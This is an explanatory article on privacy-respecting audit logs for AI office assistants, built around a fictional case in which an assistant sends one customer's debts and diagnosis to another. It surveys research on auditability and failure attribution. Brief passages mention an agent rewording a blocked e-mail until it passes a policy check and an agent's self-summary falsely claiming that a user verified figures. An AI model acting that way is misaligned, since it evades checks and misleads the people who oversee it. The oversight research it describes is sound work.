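# Accountability and error recovery with AI assistants: audit logs that respect privacy

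## What an assistant's log contains and whom it exposes

AI assistants in offices now send e-mail, edit files and change customer records on a person's behalf. Such an assistant is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as e-mail, databases or a command line. When an agent makes a mistake, the people who have to fix it have usually not watched it work, so their main evidence is the log, a stored series of entries that each record one event. The log also contains whatever the agent read and wrote during the task. In an office, this can include other people's correspondence, debts and illnesses, even those of people who have never used the assistant and may not know it exists.

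### How a log comes about and who reads it

The model inside an agent only produces text, and ordinary code turns that text into action. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses "harness" for all the code that runs between model calls. The harness finds the tool call in the model's output, runs it, adds the result to the next prompt and shortens the history when it grows too long. It also determines what goes into the log. An event that its programmers did not arrange to record may leave no evidence, however good the model is. According to the same paper, current traces omit key fields.

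Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, define a tool call as any request made through a model that causes a system outside the model to read, write, compute, retrieve or transmit information. Looking up a customer and changing the customer's address are both tool calls. They also point out that the person who asks for a task, the agent that picks the action, the software that holds the passwords and the service that receives the request may all be separate. A log entry that names only one of them is therefore rarely enough to establish who was responsible.

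A trace is the ordered record of one run, including its inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results. It should also include people's interventions. An approval is a person's recorded consent to an action the agent proposes. An override occurs when a person rejects, interrupts, corrects or reverses something the agent proposed or did. The provider builds the AI system or model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, which in an office is normally the user's employer.

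Engineers, security staff and auditors read logs for different purposes. An engineer reads a debugging trace to reproduce a fault, wants as much detail as possible, and has little use for the trace once the fault is fixed. Security staff read a security log to catch intruders and misuse, so they look for patterns across many users, such as failed logins or unusual download volumes. Auditors, regulators and customers with complaints use an audit log to establish what happened, under whose authority, and whether anyone broke the rules. They were not there when it happened and may have no reason to trust the people who were.

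Manning's *Logging best practices* similarly describes audit events as a formal record that an organisation keeps in case it later has to resolve a compliance question. The *Logging Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, advises that audit trails and security logs often belong in separate places because organisations collect them for different purposes. It gives the example of the payment card industry, where an audit log must let an independent reader reconstruct the original sequence of transactions and attribute each one.

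In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents on agents and argue that the traces in them mainly serve debugging. They write that a tool history may show that a message was sent without showing which request authorised the recipient or who can retract the message. An audit log has to record such information, and *Auditable Agents* (2026) divides that requirement into five conditions.

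### A wrong e-mail in six entries

In a fictional case, an account manager at a van-leasing firm asks the firm's AI assistant to e-mail customer A a summary of A's account. The assistant instead retrieves the records of customer B, who has the same surname, and drafts a message to A with B's figures. The account manager sees the right recipient and greeting on the approval screen, along with a balance he has no particular reason to doubt. He approves the message, the assistant sends it, and A phones the next morning to say that the figures belong to someone else.

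In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built test workflows with made-up customers. In some, they deliberately planted much the same fault, so that a filter selects customer B's rows when the request was for customer A's.

A full log of the van firm's run might look like this:

| Entry | Event | Metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 14:02:10 | Request | User ID, conversation ID, model name | The firm's standing instructions to the assistant. The user's message: "E-mail A her account summary today, I'm at the hospital with my son from three." A's e-mail address |
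| 2, 14:02:14 | Model output | Length of input and output | Reasoning text: two customers have this surname, one has paid recently, probably the one meant. Proposed tool call: look up B's account number |
| 3, 14:02:15 | Tool call: look up account | Tool name, call ID, status "success", 23 rows returned | Argument: B's account number. Result: B's name, address, balance, 23 payment records with three marked as missed, and a note that B asked for more time because of cancer treatment |
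| 4, 14:02:22 | Model output | Length of input and output | Input: everything above. Output: a draft to A with B's balance and missed payments |
| 5, 14:03:05 | Approval | User ID, decision "approve" | The draft as it stood on the screen |
| 6, 14:03:06 | Tool call: send e-mail | Tool name, call ID, status "success", message ID | A's address, subject line, full text of the message |

If the account manager asks the assistant the next day to recall the message, his override becomes a seventh log entry. That entry will probably be in a new conversation with a new ID, so someone will have to connect the two conversations.

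Failure attribution means finding the component and the step that caused a run to fail. Here the assistant goes wrong in entry 2, when it guesses between two customers, and it acts on that guess in entry 3. An investigator finds the error by comparing the request in entry 1 with the account number in entry 3. Every status in the metadata column is a success, so a metadata-only log, which keeps times, tool names, counts and statuses but not the text of prompts, results and messages, would show an assistant working normally.

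*Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from the open-source software-monitoring project OpenTelemetry, sets out a common format for such traces, with standard field names including `gen_ai.conversation.id`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result`. Most of the table fits this format, but entry 5 fits less easily because the attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has no field for an approval or an override. A deployer that wants to record who consented to what has to add its own field.

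### What each entry reveals

Entry 1 exposes the user, whose message shows that his son is in hospital and when he plans to leave work, neither of which is relevant to van leases. The message also shows that A is a customer and includes A's address. The entry exposes the employer too, because it contains the employer's standing instructions. These may include things the employer would rather not publish, such as an instruction to waive late fees only for customers who ask.

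The reasoning text in entry 2 links A and B by surname and reveals which of them has paid recently. It also contains the only stated reason for choosing B, which deserves some suspicion because a model generated it. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of forensic work on agent logs, recommends keeping the original tool calls and results in order of execution and labeling generated accounts so that nobody mistakes them for a record of events.

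Entry 3 exposes B the most. It contains B's debts and diagnosis, although nobody had asked about B and B had no dealings with the assistant. It also reveals that the employer's staff write medical details into a free-text field. The entry contains nothing about A, which is the fault an investigator is looking for.

Entries 4 and 6 record B's debts alongside A's address, which gives the employer proof that it disclosed one customer's finances to another. They also show how personal data gets copied within a trace. OpenTelemetry defines the input field of a model call as the chat history the model receives, which includes earlier tool results. Entry 4 therefore repeats everything in entry 3, including the cancer treatment, so deleting only entry 3 at B's request would leave the diagnosis in the log.

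Entries 4 and 5 together show that the account manager approved the draft 43 seconds after the assistant wrote it. An employer could use the interval to argue that he read carelessly, and could collect such intervals over a year to rank its staff. What he saw on screen may be his best defence, but nobody can establish it if entry 5 contains only the word "approve". Storing the screen would preserve that evidence but also make another copy of B's figures.

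Most of the personal data in this log sits in the prompts, the retrieved records and the reasoning text. OpenTelemetry attaches warnings to the fields for messages, tool arguments and tool results, makes those fields optional, and says that software should not capture instructions, inputs and outputs by default. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for failure attribution, needed full inputs and outputs and collected them only from tasks on public material. Collection used a browser with no personal profile, the traces were filtered for identifiers, and each released trace was then inspected by hand. An office cannot limit itself to public material, because its traces come from real customers. Protecting only the finished e-mail would not help much either. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, concludes that sensitive data can leak at any step of a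 run.

Metadata can identify people too, though it takes more work. Entry 3 records that the lookup returned 23 rows. If B is the only customer with 23 payments, a colleague who can open the customer database can work out whose account it was. Xu and colleagues found that an attacker who knows each customer's row count can sometimes identify customers this way. Tool arguments and results reveal more as they accumulate. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) inferred personal profiles from the recorded tool calls of synthetic users and warns that the same method would work on the operating logs that companies retain.

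### Four terms from data protection

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only what a stated purpose requires. It applies first to the tool, then to the log. The account summary did not require the note about cancer treatment, and if the lookup had not returned that note, it would not have ended up in entries 3 and 4.

Purpose limitation means using data only for the purpose it was collected for. If the firm records approval times to investigate errors, it may not use them to rank staff just because it has them.

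Pseudonymisation replaces a name or number with a token, such as "customer 7f3", while somebody keeps a key or another way to identify the person. A reader can still see that two entries concern the same customer. Anonymisation alters the data until nobody can reasonably tell whom it concerns, even with other information. This is hard to do with logs. Even with B's name, address and account number removed from entry 3, a colleague who remembers a customer with three missed payments and cancer treatment will still recognise B.

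### Why the useful fields are the dangerous ones

To find the fault, an investigator has to see that the request and the lookup refer to different customers. The two values that show this also identify A and B. If a filter blanks both, the investigator cannot tell whether they ever matched. Xu and colleagues observe that such deletion can hinder the investigation without protecting privacy, since it removes the comparison and may still leave a customer's address in encoded form elsewhere in the trace.

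They also observe that the diagnosis strictly requires knowing only whether the records belong to the customer in the request, not the names. The harness could check this and log a comparison fact, a statement of how two values relate that leaves out the values, such as "record owner does not match request". For the van firm, that single line would have pointed to entry 3. But someone has to think of the comparison before the run, and the line would not show why the assistant chose B. That explanation is in the reasoning text, which mentions both customers.

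Advice to companies tends to favor recording more. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of corporate security, recommends logging user input, model reasoning, outputs, tool calls and human intervention, which is nearly everything in the table's content column. Shi and DiFranzo object to keeping everything because it gives developers and auditors access to private records they don't need to see. Only 9 of the 63 documents in their sample dealt clearly with privacy or surveillance. They chose the sample for its technical detail and one person did most of the coding, so the figure indicates where public attention lies but is weak evidence of what companies do internally.

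### Four choices about a log

A firm that deploys an assistant has to decide what the harness logs, who can read the log, how long it is kept and who holds it. These choices roughly follow the stages of managing any log. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists five: generating, transmitting, storing, accessing and disposing of the data.

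What the harness records is the hardest part to correct later, because nobody can reliably add a missing field to a past run. Access to the log is easier to change. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Staff who monitor the assistant would then see that a lookup took place, but only an investigator with permission could open B's record. Shi and DiFranzo add that readers need different extracts. A developer may need the full run, while B may need only the action that concerned B, the authority the firm claims for it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get the matter corrected.

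The retention window, the time a record is kept before deletion, sets a deadline for discovering mistakes. A phoned the next morning, so almost any window would have been long enough. If A had ignored the message, B might have learned of it months later, after a thirty-day window had closed. But each additional month gives a thief or a curious colleague more time to find B's diagnosis. Contracts and laws also set both minimum and maximum retention periods.

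The employer, the assistant's provider, and an outside company that runs the monitoring software may each hold a copy of the log. The employer has a stake in the contents because entries 4 and 6 are evidence against it, and entry 5 allows it to shift the blame to the account manager. If the employer holds the only copy, the account manager and B have to take its word that nobody has changed or removed an entry.

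## What a record must contain to assign responsibility

When A phones to complain, the van-leasing firm has to find out what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. *Auditable Agents* starts from nearly the same case, an assistant that queries customer records and e-mails information it should not have disclosed, and separates three ideas that people often confuse. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system followed the rules and, if it did not, assign responsibility. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing means reconstructing events from that evidence. The firm can begin auditing on the day of the complaint, but only if it had made the system auditable before the account manager typed his request.

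The paper claims that an agent system cannot be accountable without being auditable, but this does not imply that every auditable system is accountable. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use "accountability" in a wider sense that also includes someone with the power to question those responsible and the possibility of consequences. Even a perfect log does not help B if nobody at the firm has to answer B's questions.

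### The five parts of a verdict

According to *Auditable Agents*, a defensible audit ends in a verdict V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is "comply" or "violate" under a stated rule, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the record's protection against alteration. For the van firm, the verdict might be that the assistant e-mailed B's figures to A (s) after one account lookup and one approval (c), which violated the rule that customers receive only their own figures (ν). The responsible chain is the mail tool, the assistant and the account manager (r), and the record is an ordinary database table that the firm's administrators can edit (σ).

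Each part depends on a condition that the record has to meet. Action recoverability, the condition for s, means that a reader can reconstruct what the system did. The paper measures it twice, because a log can mention an action without describing it. One measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all, and the other is the share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. Suppose the van firm needs four fields for each of three actions:

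- for the lookup, the tool, the time, the account number and the records returned
- for the approval, the person, the time, the decision and the draft
- for the sending, the tool, the time, the recipient and the text

A metadata-only log records all three actions, so it scores 100 per cent on the first measure. It scores 58 per cent on the second because it has seven of the twelve fields and lacks the five that expose A and B.

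Lifecycle coverage, the condition for c, means that the log includes every phase of a run, including blocked attempts, retries and approvals. In the paper's example, a policy check blocks the assistant's first e-mail, and the assistant changes the text and gets approval on the second attempt. A log with only the database query and the final message would look the same as the log of a clean run. Better logging does not entirely solve this, because when a log shows no retry, either there was none or it wasn't recorded. The paper leaves the problem open but suggests marking the start and end of each phase.

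Policy checkability, the condition for ν, means that a program can decide from the log whether the system followed a rule. Responsibility attribution, the condition for r, means that a reader can trace every step from the component that carried out an action back to the person who asked for it. Evidence integrity, the condition for σ, supports the other four, because a complete log is of little use if someone may have edited it. Signing the log after A's call would protect it only against later edits.

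A system counts as auditable once every measure reaches a threshold the deployer chooses, but the paper gives no guidance on setting the thresholds. Its evidence is fairly thin because it comes from tools the same researchers built, and they have not yet completed a full audit of any single system. One of these tools, Aegis, sits between the model and the tools it calls and records each call. The researchers say it captures the immediate executor of an action but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

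### One missing field

The framework covers structural rules, which a program can check, such as a requirement that the user approve every use of a certain tool. For a given log, the outcome of such a rule is comply, violate or undecidable (⊥). *Auditable Agents* proves that the outcome is ⊥ if even one field the rule requires is missing from every entry that could help decide it. The proof takes one step, because deciding the rule requires all of these fields and the log does not contain them all. The paper concedes that this is not a deep result, but it means that omitting one required field from the log format makes the rule uncheckable for every run, however many events the firm records.

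Checking the rule "the message sent must be the message approved" requires the approved text, the sent text and an identifier that ties the approval to the sending. In the van firm's full log, entries 5 and 6 contain both texts, and the texts match. If the firm follows OpenTelemetry's default and leaves the content out, or stores only the sent text, the log can't be used to determine whether the rule was followed.

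But the rule depends only on whether two texts are the same, so the firm can rewrite it to use different fields. Instead of the texts, the harness can log a keyed fingerprint of each one, which is a short code calculated from the text and a secret key. Identical texts always produce the same code, and different texts almost never do. If the calculation didn't use a secret key, a curious colleague could find the balance by trying a standard letter with one balance after another until a code matched. The two keyed codes and the identifier are enough to apply the rule, so the log doesn't need to contain B's balance.

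The harness must calculate the first code from what the screen displays and the second at the moment of sending, and both must cover the recipient's address. If the mail system adds a footer before the second calculation, the codes will differ and the firm will get a false alarm.

At the van firm the codes match because the account manager approved exactly the message the assistant sent, so the outcome is "comply". But that message contained B's debts, and matching fingerprints don't show whom a message concerns. To catch the fault, the firm needs another rule, such as "the account looked up must belong to the person in the request", and the fields to check it. These could be fingerprints of the customer number in entries 1 and 3, or the comparison fact "record owner does not match request". Entry 1 has only A's e-mail address, so the harness would first have to find out whose address it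 is.

Some rules have no such substitute. *Auditable Agents* gives the example "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer". Compliance depends on what the text means and what its reader already knows, and the paper leaves such rules as an open problem. In the van case, somebody would have to read the message, but the firm need not have kept it, because A still has the e-mail and can supply a copy. Whoever holds the key can then confirm that the copy is the text the account manager approved.

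### Whether privacy is a sixth condition

*Auditable Agents* rejects privacy as a sixth condition because it limits how a firm may collect, keep and redact evidence, but no part of the verdict depends on it. This classification seems right. If the firm let every employee read the full log, B would have a serious grievance, but an auditor could still reach a complete and well-founded verdict.

Under the paper's definition, an auditable system stays auditable when any measure improves, and no measure gets worse when the log records more personal data. The van firm's full log therefore scores at least as well as any reduced version. A deployer who compared products on these scores alone would tend to choose the one that exposes B the most.

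Once the firm deletes entries 5 and 6 to protect privacy at the end of the retention window, a rule that it could decide in the first week becomes undecidable, and the definition doesn't account for this. Some of the rules under audit are also privacy rules. One example in the paper forbids external network calls after access to a class of data unless the system has sanitised the data first. Reading the log is an action too, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging each export of audit evidence so that the firm knows who inspected what.

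Five conditions are therefore probably enough if the deployer tries to minimise exposure. It would first list the rules it expects to need to check, then keep the least revealing fields that show whether those rules were followed. *Auditable Agents* mentions selective recording, redaction and restricted access as ways to limit exposure, but states that it has not established which techniques preserve enough detail for an audit.

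### What an approval or override entry needs

The chain in r shows that the account manager approved the message, but not whether he deserves blame for it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common philosophical view that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they contributed to it and understood enough of the situation. An entry with a user ID and the word "approve" is some evidence that the user contributed, but no evidence that they understood enough.

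*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) treats approvals, overrides and corrections as part of the trace. It includes a sample log from an e-mail assistant as an illustration, not a test. The log shows who has to approve, what kind of decision it is, when to ask for approval and which channel to use. It does not include the draft on the screen, the alternatives or a deadline. A language model judged whether it was time to ask, and the log includes its reason, so part of the approval record is generated text.

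An entry that bears on blame needs more than this. For entry 5, it might contain the following:

| Field | At the van firm | Less revealing form |
|---|---|---|
| What the person saw | The draft and A's name, but no account number | Keyed fingerprint of the draft, version of the screen layout |
| Choices offered | Approve or cancel, with no button to edit the draft or open the account behind it | Already free of customer data |
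| Time available | When the draft appeared, any deadline, number of other requests waiting | Deadline and number waiting, with exact times only for investigators |
| Authority held | His role that day, including whether he could open B's account | A code for the role |
| What followed | The message sent under this approval, and any attempt to recall it | IDs, statuses, keyed fingerprint of the sent text |

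The choices a person had are easy to overlook. Faas and colleagues had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six actions, and the software let participants select six, four, two or only one of them, depending on their group. They had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. Those with one selectable action felt less responsible for a crash than the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Participants rejected all the actions in under 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing so could not save the drone.

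A user who can only choose "approve" or "cancel" is in a similar position to the study's single-action group if cancelling leaves no way to get the job done. The study measured how responsible people without drone expertise felt in a simulation, so it cannot establish how much blame anyone deserves. Its findings are still a good reason to log whether the account manager could have edited the draft.

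The entry should record both how long the approver had to decide and how long he took. Entries 4 and 5 are 43 seconds apart, but neither records when the draft appeared on his screen. Approving it that quickly looks careless if he had the whole afternoon, but much less so if thirty drafts were waiting and each request lapsed after a minute. The entry should also record what he was authorized to do at that moment, because roles change and a later check of the staff directory may give the wrong answer. If he had no right to open B's account, he could not have checked where the figures came from.

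An override entry needs the same fields and more detail on what followed. When the account manager asks the assistant to recall the message, the entry should contain what he wanted the assistant to stop or reverse, whether it did so, and whether it later tried the same action another way. The entry must also refer to the original sending, or a reader may not notice that the account manager's order came a day too late.

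### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it, as may happen to the account manager. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining auxiliary pumps. The automated system had received the reading they lacked. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers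 had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects to accounts that leave out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

The account manager was in a similar position. The assistant's input contained B's name and account number, but the draft he saw had A's name at the top.

Elish also argues that if an autopilot has not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognises, the pilot is the only part of the system left to have failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes this argument in a discussion of current AI and describes a nurse whose job has become supervising a medical chatbot and who takes the blame for missing its error. The argument applies to logs too. In the van firm's log, every tool call has the status "success", and the only human judgement after the request is in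 entry 5, so a reader looking for a failure is likely to settle on that entry.

More logging could make this worse, since each approval puts another employee's name next to a mistake, but a fuller record can also protect that employee. If entry 5 includes the screen layout, the account manager can prove that the screen showed no account number and gave him no button to check the source. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) lends this some support, arguing that an agent's explanations of itself come after the fact and that policymakers should accept records captured by the infrastructure at the time as the sole source of truth. This matters a great deal to the account manager, because an assistant's own summary could easily include "the user verified the figures" when he had only pressed a button.

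"Sole" is too strong, though, because the harness cannot capture a supervisor's remark that staff should clear their approvals before lunch. Ojewale and colleagues expect investigators to interview staff even when the trail is complete, and caution that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. A fuller record may also rightly count against the account manager, if the screen displayed B's account number beside a warning. The record does little to protect him if only his employer can read it, and Ojewale and colleagues warn that keeping logs should not legitimise the surveillance of workers.

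### Recording the decisions made before the run

The responsibility chain in *Auditable Agents* runs from the component that acted to the person who made the request, so at the van firm it ends with the account manager. It leaves out whoever left the account number off the approval screen and the executive who allowed staff to use the assistant for customer accounts. Elish's argument is largely about people like these, and the log of a single run will not identify them.

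The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose covers a model's training data, fine-tuning, evaluation, deployment and monitoring, and records human decisions alongside technical events. An "Approval" authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A "RiskWaiver" permits a departure from a standard control within a stated time or scope, and an "Attestation" is a formal statement about a matter such as licensing. Each record includes the person who owns the decision, the reason for it, the systems concerned, any conditions and the supporting documents. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank can look up which version was running, which prompt templates were active and who authorised the release. They have written a small software library to show that such logging is feasible, but they leave how auditors would use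 it to future research.

*Auditable Agents* objects that this trail follows the life of a model rather than the run of an agent. It has an event for the start of fine-tuning but none for a retry or a handoff between agents. The objection is fair, but the two records could be linked. If entry 1 included the deployment ID, an investigator could trace A's e-mail to the release of that approval screen, and from there to the person who approved the release and any check that someone had waived.

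It is natural to divide the work of logging by who controls which software. The agent's developer builds the software that records inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. The developer also builds a page where users can review what the agent did for them. The deployer adapts the logging to its business, protects the log against tampering and sets up alerts. When several agents work together across companies, whoever runs the orchestration layer (the software that distributes tasks among them) has to keep their logs consistent.

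Dividing the work this way is better than using Ojewale and colleagues' stages because it gives B an organisation to hold to account for a missing field. A single stage may involve several companies, each of which can blame another. This division does not settle how an orchestrator can connect logs that companies refuse to share. Ojewale and colleagues make the practical proposal that each company keep its own log and publish a signed reference to the relevant entry, together with a few harmless fields such as the model version. The van firm could then check which version its provider had recorded for that afternoon without access to the provider's log, and the provider would not need to see B's diagnosis.

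## Experiments on finding the cause of a failure from a log

Even if the van firm's log links every action to a component or a person, someone still has to find what caused a failure. To test how well software can find the cause, researchers collect runs in which agents failed and ask experts to mark the component and the step that caused each failure. They then give the logs, without the experts' marks, to a second language model that acts as a judge. Component accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge names the same component as the experts, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the same step.

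Most of these logs come from multi-agent systems, where one agent might plan a task, another search the web and a third check the answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that step accuracy is the stricter measure, because an agent may act many times in a run and a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step. At the van firm, one assistant produced most of the log, so an investigator would learn very little from naming the assistant.

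### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause of a failure as an error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replacing the action at step t of a failed run τ with a correct one, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, gives a new run τ′. The error at step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Some other benchmarks list every error in a run, but *DCFA* (2026) prefers the decisive one because it is the most useful place to repair the task.

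The first visible mistake may be harmless if a later agent corrects it, or it may be a late effect of an earlier error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore distinguishes the decisive step from the final symptom. In the van firm's run, the first wrong figure the account manager could see was the balance in entry 4, but the assistant had already chosen the wrong customer in entry 2.

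Judges do not usually test whether correcting the step they blame would have prevented the failure. The judge in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) infers the decisive step from the log without re-running anything, and the expert annotators also work largely by reading and reasoning. An answer therefore counts as correct in these experiments if it matches the annotators' answer, which could be wrong about the cause.

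*Seeing the Whole Elephant* defines the decisive step slightly differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent with the explicit job of catching such errors misses it, the paper assigns the failure to the later agent. In the van firm's case, the decisive error is the assistant's guess in entry 2 under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but under this one it could be the approval in entry 5, if the firm had made the account manager responsible for checking whose figures he was sending. Because the choice of definition could change the verdict, an investigator should settle on one before reading the log.

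### Who&When and the first results

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled the teams of agents for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have up to 130 steps. The tasks are practical questions that often require searching the web or reading files. Three experts spent about 84 hours annotating the runs. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their annotations and settled these by discussion.

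The researchers tried three ways of using a judge, mainly with GPT-4o. In all-at-once, the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and step at fault. In step-by-step, the judge reads one entry at a time and stops when it finds a mistake. In binary search, the judge picks the half of the log it thinks contains the error, then does the same with that half until one step remains. The table averages the results over the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task.

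| Method | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's two headline figures, 53.5 and 14.2 per cent, come from different methods. The better step result is barely above chance, and all three methods scored close to zero on logs of more than about 90 steps. Across the Magentic-One runs, though, every method correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. This overall pattern could help an engineer choose what to fix first, but it is little use to an account manager who disputes the blame for one e-mail.

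Newer judges do better. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored a range of methods, including language models from nine families, on the 126 short runs. The best method found the annotated step in 45.2 per cent of runs, against 11.9 per cent for random guessing. Zhang and colleagues' best result on those runs was 25.5 per cent, but they put random guessing at 19.1 per cent, so the two studies are not strictly comparable.

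Finding the cause of a failure is hard partly because logs contain so much irrelevant text. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through handoffs between agents and through recurring numbers or identifiers. The model acting as judge receives these related steps in detail and only a brief overview of the rest. With two recent models as judges, the method beat the most accurate earlier method by 1.84 to 3.26 per cent on Who&When and on a collection of 1,140 longer logs, while the judge processed 66 to 90 per cent less text.

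Luo and colleagues wanted to reduce cost, but their result also matters for privacy because it suggests that whoever diagnoses a fault doesn't need to read the whole log. The van firm would still have to store the whole log, since the software selects the relevant steps only after the failure.

### What judges lose without the inputs

Zhao and colleagues point out that a low score may mean the judge is weak or the log lacks the evidence. Scores on Who&When are ambiguous in this way because its logs contain each agent's output but not its full input. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports that developers could not reliably attribute the failure from these logs in at least 21 per cent of cases.

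*Seeing the Whole Elephant* introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with full inputs and outputs. The failures come from Magentic-One, Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software. The main judge, again GPT-4o, could look up individual steps and knew the correct answer or the test result. The researchers then removed parts of the log and repeated the test.

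| What the judge received | Component accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

"Metadata" here means the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the design of the system. It does not include times and statuses, so this does not test the metadata-only log described earlier.

The unrounded figures for the full trace are 65.9 and 30.3 per cent. The paper reports an improvement of up to 76 per cent, but this is relative. Step accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, from 17 to 30 per cent. Even with the full trace, the judge picked the wrong step in about seven runs out of ten.

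Logged inputs help because an output alone does not show what information the agent had. If the van firm had stored only the draft in entry 4, an investigator could see that the balance was wrong but not whether the assistant had copied it correctly from B's record, misread A's record or made it up. Each fault needs a different repair. The input would show which fault occurred, but it also mentions B's cancer treatment.

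Early mistakes were particularly hard to find in Magentic-One. When the failure lay in the first third of a run, the judge found the faulty step 8 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the middle third and 52 per cent for the last. The paper suggests that a bad plan often has no visible effect until later work fails, whereas a late failure tends to leave an obvious contradiction nearby.

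Human experts do not always agree on the step either. Before discussion, the three annotators' agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They later reached consensus on every case, but a firm that has only one person read a log should expect that a second reader would sometimes disagree.

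The paper also tested whether re-running the system would help find the mistake. The judge proposed up to three suspect steps. For each one, the software replayed the run to that step, changed the input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake and monitored the next three steps. Step accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent and component accuracy from 65.9 to 66.7 per cent. These gains are modest for such a complex procedure, and three steps were too few to show whether the whole task would have succeeded. To try it, the van firm would need a safe copy of its mail system and customer database, because a replay on the live systems might send A another wrong e-mail.

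### Knowing that a run failed, but not where

For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted faults themselves, so they knew the true origin without asking annotators. In their synthetic workflows, agents update a ticket, document or order, and a final check compares the result with the intended record. To plant a fault, they inserted a reference to the wrong record at a chosen component. The reference was valid, so nothing seemed wrong for several steps. A later component then looked it up, the agent successfully updated the wrong record, and the final check reported a mismatch. Much the same happened at the van firm, except that it had no final check.

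The main set contains 96 clean runs and 216 faulty ones. The faulty runs come in pairs that share a task, symptom and outcome but have different origins, so a judge can't find the origin by learning what a typical failure looks like. Zhu and Pu showed five recent models six versions of each run, one complete and five with different fields removed. The reduced versions included a metadata version and two that kept only generic fields from the common formats OpenTelemetry and OpenInference.

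With the complete log, the judges found the exact origin step in 33.8 to 97.2 per cent of the faulty runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 shared the top score. With the metadata version or either of the two common formats, they could still tell failed runs from clean ones, scoring 99.5 to 100 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed failures and false alarms. But they found the origin step in at most 0.5 per cent of faulty runs, and they named the correct component about one time in nine, the rate expected from guessing among nine components.

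In the metadata version, 97.9 per cent of the judges' answers mistakenly named the step where the wrong record was updated as the cause. By the same logic, a thin log of the van firm's run would draw attention to entry 6, where the e-mail was sent, or to the approval just before it.

Detection worked because the workflow ended with a check against the record known to be correct, and the reduced logs kept the result. A firm without such a check is unlikely to detect faults this well. The van firm learned of its mistake only because A phoned. For the common formats, Zhu and Pu tested a conservative set of generic fields, but OpenTelemetry also lets a deployer switch on the recording of content. The experiment shows what a firm loses by leaving content out, but it doesn't show that the format can't hold it.

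In a second experiment, the researchers removed one group of fields at a time. The table gives the lowest and highest step accuracy among the five judges on 144 faulty runs.

| Fields in the log | Step accuracy |
|---|---|
| All seven groups | 40.3–100% |
| All except decision content | 0% |
| All except provenance | 9.0–66.0% |
| All except tool inputs and state changes | 81.2–100% |
| Identity, decision content, provenance and final check only | 86.1–100% |
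| The same without identity | 5.6–61.8% |
| Tool data, final check and failure status only | 0% |

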